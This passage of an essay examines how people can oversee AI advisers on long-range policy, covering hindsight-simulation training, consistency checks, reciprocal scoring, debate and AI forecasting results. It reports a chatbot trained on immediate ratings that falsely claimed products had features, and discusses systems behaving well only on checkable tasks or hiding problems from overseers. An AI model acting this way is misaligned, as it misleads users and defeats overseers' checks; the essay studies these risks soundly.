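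The last option is to make the forecaster commit at the start to a complete theory, which gives a probability for every event after every possible history. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test that uses such a theory to catch ignorant forecasters while rarely rejecting a true theory. Forecasts a fixed number of years ahead are not enough. For policy advice, the closest equivalent is a memo in which the adviser states in advance what to expect if exports fall in the second year, if they rise, if a rival responds, and so on. No real memo could cover every branch, but an AI system could cover many more than a human adviser would have time to.

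The third condition is the most worrying for AI, because developers who train a system to do well on a published score have, in effect, shown it the test. The theorem proves only that a winning strategy exists, not that training would find it. For now, the theorem is a good reason not to certify an AI adviser on calibration alone, but a weak argument against comparing several systems on the same resolved questions.

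### Simulating the outcome instead of waiting

When useful outcomes arrive too late, a developer could try to simulate them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", tested this on chatbots that help people shop, choose restaurants or pick courses. In ordinary RLHF, a rater judges a conversation when it ends, so she has to guess how the advice will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. In hindsight training, another model simulates what the user does next and what comes of it, and the rater sees the result before she judges.

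In the shopping version, the chatbot sees a table of three products with their prices and features, and the customer doesn't. The customer might want a television with 8K resolution. The researchers score her decision by what they call "true utility". Buying a television without 8K scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. If she buys one with 8K, the score is the price of the cheapest 8K television in the table divided by what she paid, so paying $500 when she could have bought one for $400 scores 0.8.

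A larger language model played the customers and raters during training. When the raters scored the chatbot at the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose over training while true utility fell below zero, and the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With simulated hindsight, satisfaction and true utility both rose, and the chatbot said when no product met the requirement.

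Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in each way. The participants rated the chatbot before and after they learned whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
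| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is strong evidence that people can fail to tell good advice from bad when they judge too early. They rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one was misleading them. The second row supports the reply to the slow-feedback view, because the same people saw the difference as soon as they knew the outcome. The chatbot didn't need a capability lead to mislead them. It was a small model with eight billion parameters, and its advantage was that it could see the product table.

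The improvement also carried over to other tasks. The developers trained the chatbot only on shopping, but its average score on a set of tests for made-up facts rose from 0.44 to 0.50. After ordinary RLHF, it scored 0.43.

According to Liang and colleagues, the method works even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate, because the simulation's errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the user. If the simulator uses only the customer's choice of television, the chatbot gains nothing by making a television sound better. The simulator must not have access to the conversation, or the chatbot might learn to influence it too.

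But this removes only the incentive to mislead the reader. In the shopping experiment, the simulated outcome came from a table listing whether the television had 8K resolution. No such table exists for a ten-year industrial policy, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for long processes with many stages. If the simulator wrongly predicts that subsidies nearly always create lasting industries, training will reward advice to subsidise, and the system will learn the mistake without any attempt to deceive. A ministry could discover the mistake by comparing the simulator's predictions with the results of real policies, but it would have to wait for those results too.

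## Ways to grade advice before or without outcomes

A ministry that can't wait for real policies to test its simulator needs another check when it decides. In the simple model, overseers in the slow domain who had a check with a noise of 2 were right at least 69% of the time, however far ahead the AI system got. But that assumed the AI's lead had no effect on the check. If a lead of 3 quadruples the check's noise, as it does the noise of the overseer's own judgement, she is right 56% of the time, barely above the 53% she would reach without the check. A substitute for outcomes therefore stays useful as AI improves only if it doesn't depend on someone who understands the advice.

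### Looking for contradictions

The rules that exposed Leela's blunders worked without anyone knowing the best move, and similar rules work on forecasts. For example, the chance that an event will happen and the chance that it won't must add up to 100%. Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-4 broke this rule on short forecasting questions. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) collects ten such rules and automates the test. A language model writes a set of logically related questions, the forecaster answers each one separately, and a program checks the answers against the rule.

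Suppose a ministry asks an AI adviser three questions about its battery plan. The adviser gives a 60% chance that the new power grid will be ready by 2030, a 50% chance that battery exports will reach their target if the grid is ready, and a 40% chance that both will happen. Even without knowing anything about batteries, the ministry can tell that at least one of these numbers is wrong, because the third has to equal the product of the other two, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

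A gambler could also make money from the contradiction. He sells the adviser a 40-cent ticket that pays $1 if both things happen. He bets 30 of those cents on the grid being ready on time, which at the adviser's odds pays 50 cents, and arranges to bet that 50 cents on exports if the grid is ready. He keeps the other 10 cents whatever happens. If the grid is late, he loses his 30 cents and owes nothing on the ticket. If the grid is ready but exports fall short, he loses the 50 cents he won and again owes nothing. If both happen, his 50 cents becomes $1, which covers what he owes on the ticket.

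Paleka and colleagues score inconsistency by a guaranteed profit of this kind. If an adviser gives an event a chance of *a* and its opposite a chance of *b*, the score is

−2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)),

which is zero when *a* and *b* add up to 1. Chances of 50% and 60% score about 0.01, and the researchers count anything at or above that as a failure. Chances of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but they score about 0.057. That seems right, because the adviser has put the chance of the event not happening at 11% in one answer and 1% in the other.

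To learn whether consistent forecasters are also accurate, the researchers tested eight language models on questions that had resolved by August 2024. Following the rule from the battery example predicted accuracy best. Models that broke it less had better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the rule about an event and its opposite, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so the more consistent models tended to forecast worse on the news questions.

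One reason for the difference may be that some rules are easy to satisfy without knowing anything. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten rules. He fails the battery rule, because half of 50% is 25%, not 50%, and the two others that also require him to add or multiply probabilities exactly. On the news questions, the three rules he fails had the highest correlations with accuracy.

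Some of the correlation also arises because better models are better at most things. The models' error rates on a general academic exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets of questions. Inconsistency across all ten rules correlated with the Brier scores at 0.62 and 0.49, or at 0.85 and 0.66 by a second measure of inconsistency. So the checks predicted the Brier scores better than the exam did, though not by much on the first measure.

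The result that matters most for oversight is that making a forecaster more consistent did not reliably make it more accurate. They adjusted GPT-4o mini's answers to related questions until the answers agreed. The model became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably on the other rules. The battery adviser could likewise remove its contradiction by changing 40% to 30%, but the ministry would still not know whether the grid really has a 60% chance of being ready.

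Consistency checks don't need a competent judge, so they don't directly weaken as an AI's lead over its judges grows. But a better system will probably contradict itself less often, so the checks will find little, whether or not its advice is sound. It is also unknown whether consistency goes with accuracy on forecasts several years ahead. The researchers published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, and nobody will know until then.

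### Rewarding agreement with other forecasters

A tournament organiser who can't score forecasts against the truth can score them against other people's forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a method called "reciprocal scoring", in which the organiser divides forecasters with good records into separate teams. Each forecaster earns more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to research the question and report honestly, she does best by submitting her own best guess at the truth.

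This depends on what forecasters expect of each other. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize if they give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could win by all doing serious modelling and saying 500 million, or by all saying zero without doing any work. If everyone knows that at least one of them always does the work, and that careful work leads to the same answer, then only the careful answer wins.

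The method pays people right away, which is especially useful for forecasts of disaster. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a firm that asks an adviser how likely it is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay him afterwards if he is right. The firm can pay him only if it survives, so he earns the most by saying zero.

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people who forecast ten things, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, about four weeks ahead. They promised one group prizes for coming closest to the real outcome and another group prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of 17 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. A third group entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter. The table shows each group's median error in standard deviations.

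| | Error of the central forecast | Error across the forecaster's whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prizes for matching the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| The superforecasters themselves | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the central forecast, people did as well when they tried to predict the superforecasters' answers as when they tried to predict the truth. Across the whole range, they did slightly worse when predicting the superforecasters, a statistically significant difference. This is good evidence that the method can replace outcomes as an incentive. But as Lehmann points out, the participants were predicting people much better than themselves, whom they may have seen as a close stand-in for the truth, so two teams of equals might behave differently.

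An AI adviser would reverse the situation in the experiment. If the system forecasts better than the people it has to match, reciprocal scoring rewards it for predicting what they will think, mistakes included. Karger and colleagues discuss a milder version, in which a forecaster has read an obscure article that the other team may have missed. If each of 50 people on that team has a 10% chance of finding it, the team misses it only 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰), so she scores best by using it. When an AI system notices something that no person would, the other team has no chance of finding it, so the system scores best by leaving it out.

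### When every forecaster makes the same mistake

The method also cannot detect an error that everyone shares. Suppose both teams expect an economy to grow by 5%, but it will grow by 3%. If the penalty is the squared distance from the other team's median, a forecaster who says 5% loses nothing, while one who correctly says 3% loses 4 points.

A second study by Karger and colleagues had a similar result. In the summer of 2020, 22 experienced forecasters in two teams estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how many would die under each of 13 policies. The teams didn't communicate, but their rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

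The forecasters' error for 2020 was more than twice the benefit they expected from the best package of policies, which was a little over 40,000 lives. Their ranking of the policies could still be right, because a forecaster who expects too few deaths both with and without a mask mandate may get the difference about right. Karger and colleagues found that the ranking agreed with later research in some places, such as the weak effect of banning very large gatherings, but not on stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Both teams were far too optimistic about the total, and their agreement with each other didn't reveal this.

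Forecasters might also collude. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment in which a simple game paid people for matching each other's reports. They quickly learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better, while a control group paid a flat fee was more truthful. The game made coordination easy, and telling the truth required no effort, so it is a harsh test of such schemes. After reviewing more than 25 of them, Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend any for policy yet, mainly because people find them hard to understand. AI systems may understand them more easily, but copies of one model could probably also coordinate without communicating.

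*Self-resolving prediction markets* try to make agreement more informative. In the version that Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) describe in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, the market works like this:

1. Participants arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds whatever she knows and states a new probability.
2. After each forecast, the market ends with a small fixed probability.
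3. When it ends, the last forecast stands in for the truth. Earlier participants earn money if they moved the probability towards it and lose money if they moved it away.
4. The last few participants receive a flat fee, because too few people came after them to judge them by.

A participant who moves the market from 50% to 70% earns 0.8 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.17, if the last forecast is 80%. If the last forecast is 40%, she loses about 0.17. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing, so a crowd gets no reward for lazily agreeing. Many people with their own information make forecasts between her and the last forecaster, so she can do little to mislead the last one. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is her best strategy if everyone else is honest.

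The proof assumes that participants share the same starting beliefs and that their evidence is independent given the truth. Suppose ten people each have evidence that makes "yes" twice as likely as "no". If the evidence is independent, the odds multiply to 1,024 to 1, and the market should reach 99.9%. If all ten have read the same report, it should stop at 67%. Participants who don't realise they share a source will still push the market to 99.9%, and the payments will reward all of them for doing so. Srinivasan and colleagues did not run the market with real people, and they call such tests the most important next step.

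The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used agreement to weigh very long-range forecasts. Forecasters gave their own estimates and also predicted what others would say. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who predicted others best put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, against 7% for the fifth who predicted them worst. Among subject experts the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The people who best understand other views may well have better estimates. But someone with typical views can predict other people's answers just by reporting her own, so the best predictors could also be the people whose own estimates were typical.

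### Checking the steps instead of the result

Process supervision means judging how a system reached its advice. Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, argued for building AI systems from steps that people can understand and training them on feedback about each step. They recommended this particularly for long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research, where there is no outcome to train on. A system that is never rewarded for the final result also has less incentive to fake that result.

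Pozniak and Sania propose something similar for foreign policy. They would divide the work into limited tasks, grade each task separately and leave people to combine the results.

| Stage | What the AI system produces | What checkers can grade |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A map of the actors, their interests and their constraints | Sources, omissions, whether it marks uncertainty |
| Analysis | An assessment of signs that a conflict may escalate | Calibration, false alarms, resistance to manipulation |
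| Strategy | A menu of policy options | Legality, trade-offs, less escalatory alternatives |
| Execution | Flagged clauses in a draft agreement | Accuracy of citations, how well it tracks obligations |
| Monitoring | A report on whether the parties are complying | Sources, consistency over time, handling of conflicting evidence |

For each task, researchers would write down in advance which parts they can grade directly, which parts need expert judgement and which parts nobody can resolve. Pozniak and Sania also want to compare officials alone, the AI system alone and the two together, so that a ministry can see whether it is losing its own skills. Nobody has yet tested the proposal in a ministry.

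The tasks in the table are much easier to grade than whether a policy will work. An official can check a citation in minutes, and a lawyer can say whether an option is legal. These checks help catch careless or invented work. But the most important decision is in the strategy row, where the checker can confirm only that the menu includes a cautious option, not that this option is the best one.

Combining the separately checked sections of a memo runs into the problem of correlated evidence that Bowkis and colleagues raise about alignment research. Suppose three sections conclude that a rival won't retaliate against a subsidy, and all three rely on the same assessment of the rival's interests from the research stage. Each checker takes that assessment as given and passes his section, even if the assessment is wrong. Someone has to estimate how much the sections depend on one another, which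 again requires grading by judgement.

Process supervision therefore needs competent judges, though each has to understand only one piece. This probably lets it work when the AI is further ahead of its judges than judging the whole memo would allow. It stops working when the best advice relies on steps that people can't follow.

Overseers can also judge the adviser itself. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it, including the AI system and its training. A developer can study how a system's behaviour on tasks that people grade well carries over to tasks they grade badly. Carlsmith thinks such experiments can be very informative as long as the system isn't deliberately misleading the experimenters. A deceptive system could behave well on every task it identified as checkable.

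Carlsmith expects this kind of evidence to matter most for what he calls conceptual research, where experiments and proofs settle little and people have to rely on "just thinking about it". His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where he thinks humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement than in physics or biology. Much of strategy fits this description. He is more hopeful about work that experiments can test, and wants AI systems to do a lot of it first, including research on how to evaluate conceptual work.

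### Letting two advisers argue

Debate between two AI systems assumes that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend, so a judge may be able to follow an argument she couldn't have settled alone.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, against 60% without one. Language-model judges improved from 48% to 76%. These gains are large, but the debaters had more information than the judges, and not necessarily more ability. They could quote the story, and a program verified the quotations for the judge. In a debate about a ten-year plan, there is no text that contains the answer.

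Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also studied gaps in ability by having weaker models judge stronger ones on mathematics, code and logic as well as reading. Debate again beat the judge's unaided answers when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when the debaters had no extra information. On every kind of task, debate did better than "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. Consultancy is the more relevant baseline for a minister who has one AI adviser and can't ignore it.

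*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested debate on more political questions. People with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it more accurately after hearing two AI systems argue opposite sides than after talking to one adviser, though the sceptics gained less. This is encouraging for disputes where people already have strong opinions, but the study could use only claims that scientists had largely settled.

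Judges have to be able to tell which side has the better argument, so debate should weaken as the AI's lead over them grows. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, the fitted lines for the debate game put judges barely above chance at a gap of 400 Elo points. Carlsmith similarly finds it hard to believe that any AI assistance would enable average online crowd workers to evaluate new research in string theory.

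Debate also can't expose a mistake that neither side notices. If two systems learned from the same data that the rival never retaliates, they will argue about construction costs and leave retaliation out. Bowkis and colleagues add that no one yet has a good way to handle correlated evidence in debate. A debater can point out that two reports share a source, but the overseer still has to judge how much to discount them and may get that wrong.

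### Asking a better judge later

Overseers could also wait for a more capable judge instead of waiting for the outcome. One version of this proposal has three steps:

1. An adviser, human or AI, records a strategy today.
2. Everyone agrees that in ten years, or as soon as some AI system meets an agreed standard of trustworthiness, the most trusted system available will grade the strategy on a numerical scale.
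3. Forecasters today predict that grade, and the ministry uses their predictions to choose between strategies.

A future judge could grade the plans that the government rejected, which have no outcomes to measure. It could also estimate how much of a success would have happened without the plan, which the outcome alone doesn't show. An official could use a prediction of a strategy's grade without understanding the strategy today.

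The proposal assumes that people will have good reasons to trust some future system's judgement of strategy. Nobody can score its skill at strategy directly, so they would have to infer it from the system's record on other tasks. The future judge could also inherit the mistakes of the systems it will grade, for example if its developers train it on those systems' writing. And it will need a definition of success. A numerical scale doesn't settle whether Made in China 2025 should lose marks for stagnant productivity, so the people who set up the scheme have to decide that in advance or leave it to the judge.

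The predictions in the third step have the same weakness as any other long-range forecast. Until the first grades arrive, nobody knows who is good at predicting them, and by then most of today's AI forecasters will be out of use. A ministry could give forecasters feedback sooner by asking them to predict how next year's best system will grade the advice, but that system would be only slightly better at grading than the ones available now.

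The judge wouldn't have to grade everything. Lehmann notes that under a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, an honest forecast remains the best one even if the organiser checks only some of the questions. He suggests asking experts whether ten published studies would replicate when there is money to repeat only one. A ministry could likewise choose one memo in twenty at random, after the advice is in, and pay for an exhaustive review by a panel of experts this year or by a trusted AI system later. Checking one memo in twenty would cut the expected penalty for exaggeration to a twentieth, so the ministry would have to make the stakes on each review twenty times higher to have the same effect. Advisers would also have to believe that the reviews will take place, which is easier to arrange with a panel that meets this year than with an AI system that doesn't exist yet.

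## Whether AI gains a lead where feedback is slow

How much a ministry needs review panels or future judges depends on how good its AI adviser becomes at strategy. In the simple model, oversight of strategy failed even when the AI had only a modest lead. But AI may not gain even that lead, because its training depends on the same feedback that the overseers lack.

### Training needs something to reward

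Wei's version of this argument, which he calls "verifier's law", is that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Karpathy says that if nobody can check the work, the system can't practise it, so it has to learn by imitating people or by generalising from other tasks, which may not work.

Delayed feedback also makes learning harder, as Barak and Edelman describe in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). If a system learns whether its actions worked only at the end of a long series, and each action has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, about 60% of attempts survive ten actions but only 0.6% survive a hundred. The system then has few successes to learn from. AlphaZero did well at chess partly because it could go back to an earlier position and try a different move, but a government can't go back ten years to change its choice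 of battery factories.

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI systems have solved them. But he also says that hard-to-verify benchmarks would struggle to become popular. The record therefore shows that AI does well where people can measure it, but is much weaker evidence of how it does elsewhere. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) similarly reports that easily graded reasoning tests no longer distinguish the best systems, and that evaluators have been slow to build tests of work that is hard to grade.

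*6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* argues that the rule underrates AI's prospects in strategy. AI systems have improved at parts of programming that no test checks, such as keeping code simple and writing clear documentation. Developers could measure strategic skill indirectly, for example by having a system forecast events, play the strategy game *Civilization*, or predict what particular experts would conclude after long reflection.

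The programming example is weaker than it sounds. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests, so the AI was worse at the parts of the job that the tests didn't check. A system that learns to predict experts' conclusions is rewarded for matching them, so it may reach their level but not exceed it. The proposal about forecasting is more promising, because the outcomes eventually become known.

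If the verifiability argument is right, both views may predict little trouble in slow fields. On the lead view, an adviser with no lead is no harder to oversee than a colleague. On the slow-feedback view, officials remain poor judges, but they have less reason to rely on a system that is obviously bad at strategy. The weakness may not be obvious, though, because training on readers' approval could produce a system that is mediocre at strategy and excellent at writing about it. Verifier's law predicts such a system as much as it predicts an obviously weak one.

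### How much extra skill is worth

Barak and Edelman also argue that AI has less to gain in strategy, however good its training. In weather forecasting, they note, complex models do much better than simple rules a few days ahead, but this advantage shrinks over longer periods until no forecast beats the seasonal average. They expect the same pattern with companies and countries, where many unpredictable people interact over a long time. An AI engineer would then be far more useful than an AI chief executive, who would have only a small advantage over a human one with good AI tools.

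They support this with test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Men who became doctors averaged 7.4 and economists 7.0, while chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7, members of parliament 6.4 and mayors 6.2. They reason that if fast information processing were the key to leading a country, leaders should come from the very top of the score distribution.

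Paul Christiano called this the weakest point of the essay. He replied that competent executives are quite clever even if they aren't the cleverest people, that experience also matters a lot, and that boards don't choose perfectly. He took executives' high pay as some evidence that their ability has large effects on their firms. A pattern in the Swedish figures also fits his reading. Average scores rose with the scale of the decisions, from 5.8 for chief executives of the smallest firms to 6.2 at medium-sized firms and 6.7 at large ones. The figures are weak evidence either way, though, because they don't measure how well the executives did their jobs.

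Christiano agreed that AI's comparative advantage will probably be in short, well-defined decisions, but AI could still have an advantage in strategy. A system could be a hundred times better than people at writing code and also slightly better than ministers at industrial policy.

Small returns to skill would also make oversight failures less harmful. In the simple model, one answer was better than the other by 1 unit, and an overseer in the slow domain picked it 63% of the time when the AI had no lead. If the better strategy is only 0.5 units better, she picks it 57% of the time. Oversight is worse by the definition used here, but she loses about 0.22 units per decision on average instead of 0.37. If Barak and Edelman are right, strategy may be a field where overseers fail early but it doesn't matter very much.

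However, strategy is about choosing what to do, which doesn't always require the kind of prediction in the weather comparison. Nobody can forecast rainfall on a given day next year, but an engineer can still say that a town on a flood plain should have a levee. Some of the best strategies work because they don't depend on knowing what will happen. Barak and Edelman make a similar point when they argue that elaborate plans of moves and countermoves are fragile in an unpredictable world. If they are right, good strategic advice should usually be possible to explain, such as "sell at a loss to gain market share", and an overseer has a better chance of understanding it than of understanding why AlphaZero moved its queen to c1.

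Christiano also had a worry that doesn't depend on AI being good at strategy. A system that is only as good as people at long-range planning could still be far better at fast tasks, such as writing software, editing logs or guessing what a reviewer will check. If developers punish it whenever they discover months later that it hid a problem, it might learn not to hide problems, or to hide only those that nobody will discover. In that case, a lead in fast fields makes late feedback less reliable in slow ones. Christiano was reasoning about future training, and he put the chance of a significant problem of this kind at about 40%, which he called a wild guess.

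### How good AI has become at forecasting

Forecasting is the part of strategic work that can be scored against known outcomes, so it's the best place to see whether AI can gain skill at that work. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a benchmark called ForecastBench, which asks AI systems about events that haven't happened yet. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). Extending the trend, the institute projected that AI would catch up in late 2026.

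It happened slightly sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. On questions about economic statistics, share prices and other data series, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard.

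"Indistinguishable" here means only that the test found no statistically significant difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41, so if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about 41% of the time. The superforecasters had also made their forecasts only once, in 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems that answered different questions later. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with human forecasts from a single point in time. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute lists the same weakness among its caveats and plans to collect new human forecasts this autumn.

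Another objection concerns the questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where the institute thinks human-like judgement matters most. For each question, forecasters saw the market's probability from ten days earlier. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates the score someone would get by submitting that probability unchanged.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions (higher is better) |
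|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the market's number | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the market's number | 68.1 |
| Copies the market's number | 70.9 |
| The superforecasters of 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of the 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did significantly worse than the number they had been shown. After Dominus corrected for the number of tests, none clearly beat it, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The baseline models don't have the tools and extra instructions that the best entries use, so the second row understates what AI can do alone. Still, the results are a reason for caution about using AI for strategy. No market publishes a probability that a ten-year battery plan will succeed, and a system that looks skilled when it can start from a crowd's forecast may do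 worse without one.

Live contests avoid the problem of the old human forecasts. In the first months of 2026, Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, matched a team of ten AI systems against ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The AI team couldn't see the professionals' answers. Its average score was −1.25, where zero means a draw (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37). The equivalent score in the second quarter of 2025 was −20.03. Nine of the ten professionals still outscored every individual AI system.

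On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth in a field of hundreds. The winner's developer said he had spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported in July that Metaculus users had put the chance of an AI victory that summer at 15%. The result of a single tournament depends a lot on luck, and the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best.

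Some developers have also made money. One of the people behind the startup Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That is hard without beating some of the prices, but people tell the story because it is exceptional. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, offers another explanation besides better judgement, which is that an AI system can search far more markets for mispriced bets than a person can, covering hundreds a week.

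Superforecasters are also better at forecasting than most of the people who oversee AI, since few ministries have one reviewing their memos. By the time GPT-4.5 was the best model in the institute's sample, the typical forecast from the public had already fallen from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd. Most officials probably forecast better than the public but worse than superforecasters. So AI has very likely gained a lead over its typical overseers in forecasting the next few months, even if it never surpasses the best human forecasters.

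AI may not gain a lead where feedback is slow. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error comes from randomness in the events. Parity in 2026 fits their prediction, but it also fits a trend in which AI keeps improving. Alexander, who usually disagrees with them, expects it to become clear within the next year or two which is right.

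### From questions about months to questions about decades

All of these results come from short-term questions. Metaculus's contest in early 2026 used events that resolved by May, and the Cup covers four months. ForecastBench waits 50 days after entry before adding a system to its main leaderboard, which is long for an AI benchmark but very short for industrial policy. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the startup Mantic, told Hindustan Times that humans still forecast better over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this rigorously.

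Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely it was that colds would become half as common in the United States by 2040. One estimated 7% after spending five minutes and consulting 212 sources, the other estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%. The agreement is reassuring evidence that the systems are sensible, but little evidence that they are right, since all three probably reasoned from the same history of failed vaccines.

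Some evidence suggests that skill carries over to longer horizons. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from events that wouldn't 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. So among people, skill at short-range forecasting carries over to forecasts most of a year ahead. The evidence from Tetlock's 25-year records is mixed, since experts had a clear advantage on one subject and none on the other.

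But the source of AI's advantage matters. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen attributes it mainly to research. He says an AI system can do in half an hour what would take him a week, and can support almost every step of a forecast with historical frequencies. Those frequencies help enormously with elections, of which there have been thousands, but less with a question such as whether a country should build its power grid before its battery factories, for which the history is short and the cases differ.

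Some forecasting habits that work on short-term questions could do harm on long-term ones. In its standard instructions, Metaculus tells its own AI forecasters to favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice for the next three months, but Sempere suspected the same habit of misleading people over longer periods. The clearest warning is that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. One possible reason is that starting from past frequencies works badly when a trend is accelerating. Another is that all these questions depend on a single trend, so the repeated misses may reflect a single error.

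Developers might be able to train AI directly on questions that took, say, ten years to resolve, because once the answer is known, they can reuse the question as often as they like. Startups already do this with recent events. They restrict a system to information from before the event, let it forecast, change its instructions or sources, and run it again on the same question. A human forecaster couldn't do this without forgetting the result. Wei recommends this approach when he says that preparing an answer key in advance can make a hard task easy to verify. This kind of training could weaken the verifiability argument considerably, because delay would no longer matter for any kind of question that history has already answered.

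Testing a model on past questions is difficult because language models learn from text that may mention how things turned out. A model asked to forecast the 2010s from the standpoint of 2010 may remember what happened. The ideal experiment, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, would remove all knowledge of modern events from a system before testing it. Even careful tests on recent questions can leak answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) discusses a system that scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111 on two past rounds of ForecastBench, but 1.65% of its search results had leaked later information. By the sample-size formula used earlier for Brier scores, confirming a true gap of 0.003 would take about 19,600 independent questions, so a small leak could easily account for it. History can supply many ten-year questions, but they come from only a few separate decades.

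Another approach is to measure an AI system's advantage at one, three and twelve months and see how fast it shrinks. Suppose the system beats a ministry's forecasters by 0.04 on the Brier score at one month, and the gap halves each time the horizon doubles, roughly as Barak and Edelman would expect. The same formula, with the same assumed spread of 0.15, gives the number of independent questions needed to detect the gap.

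| Horizon | Gap in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.04 | 110 |
| One year | 0.0033 | 15,900 |
| Ten years | 0.00033 | 1.6 million |

At ten years, the advantage would be tiny and nobody could detect it. It would be about the same as the gap between knowing the true probability and being two percentage points off. If the advantage stayed at 0.04 instead, 110 independent questions would be enough to detect it, but the ministry would have to wait ten years for the answers. A steep decline in the advantage between one month and one year would be good evidence for Barak and Edelman's view, and researchers could measure it by the end of 2027.

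Advice also depends on conditional forecasts, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime. About a year ago, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement but still rated AI below the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

To test forecasts about causes, the institute is using Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and replay from that point many times to measure the decision's effect, which a government can never do. Because a game covers centuries in hours, the same method could probably also test long-range forecasting skill. The results will show how much worse a system is at judging decisions than at predicting events inside the game. Assuming the same gap outside the game would be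 a guess, though a reasonable starting point.

### Advice and research with measured results

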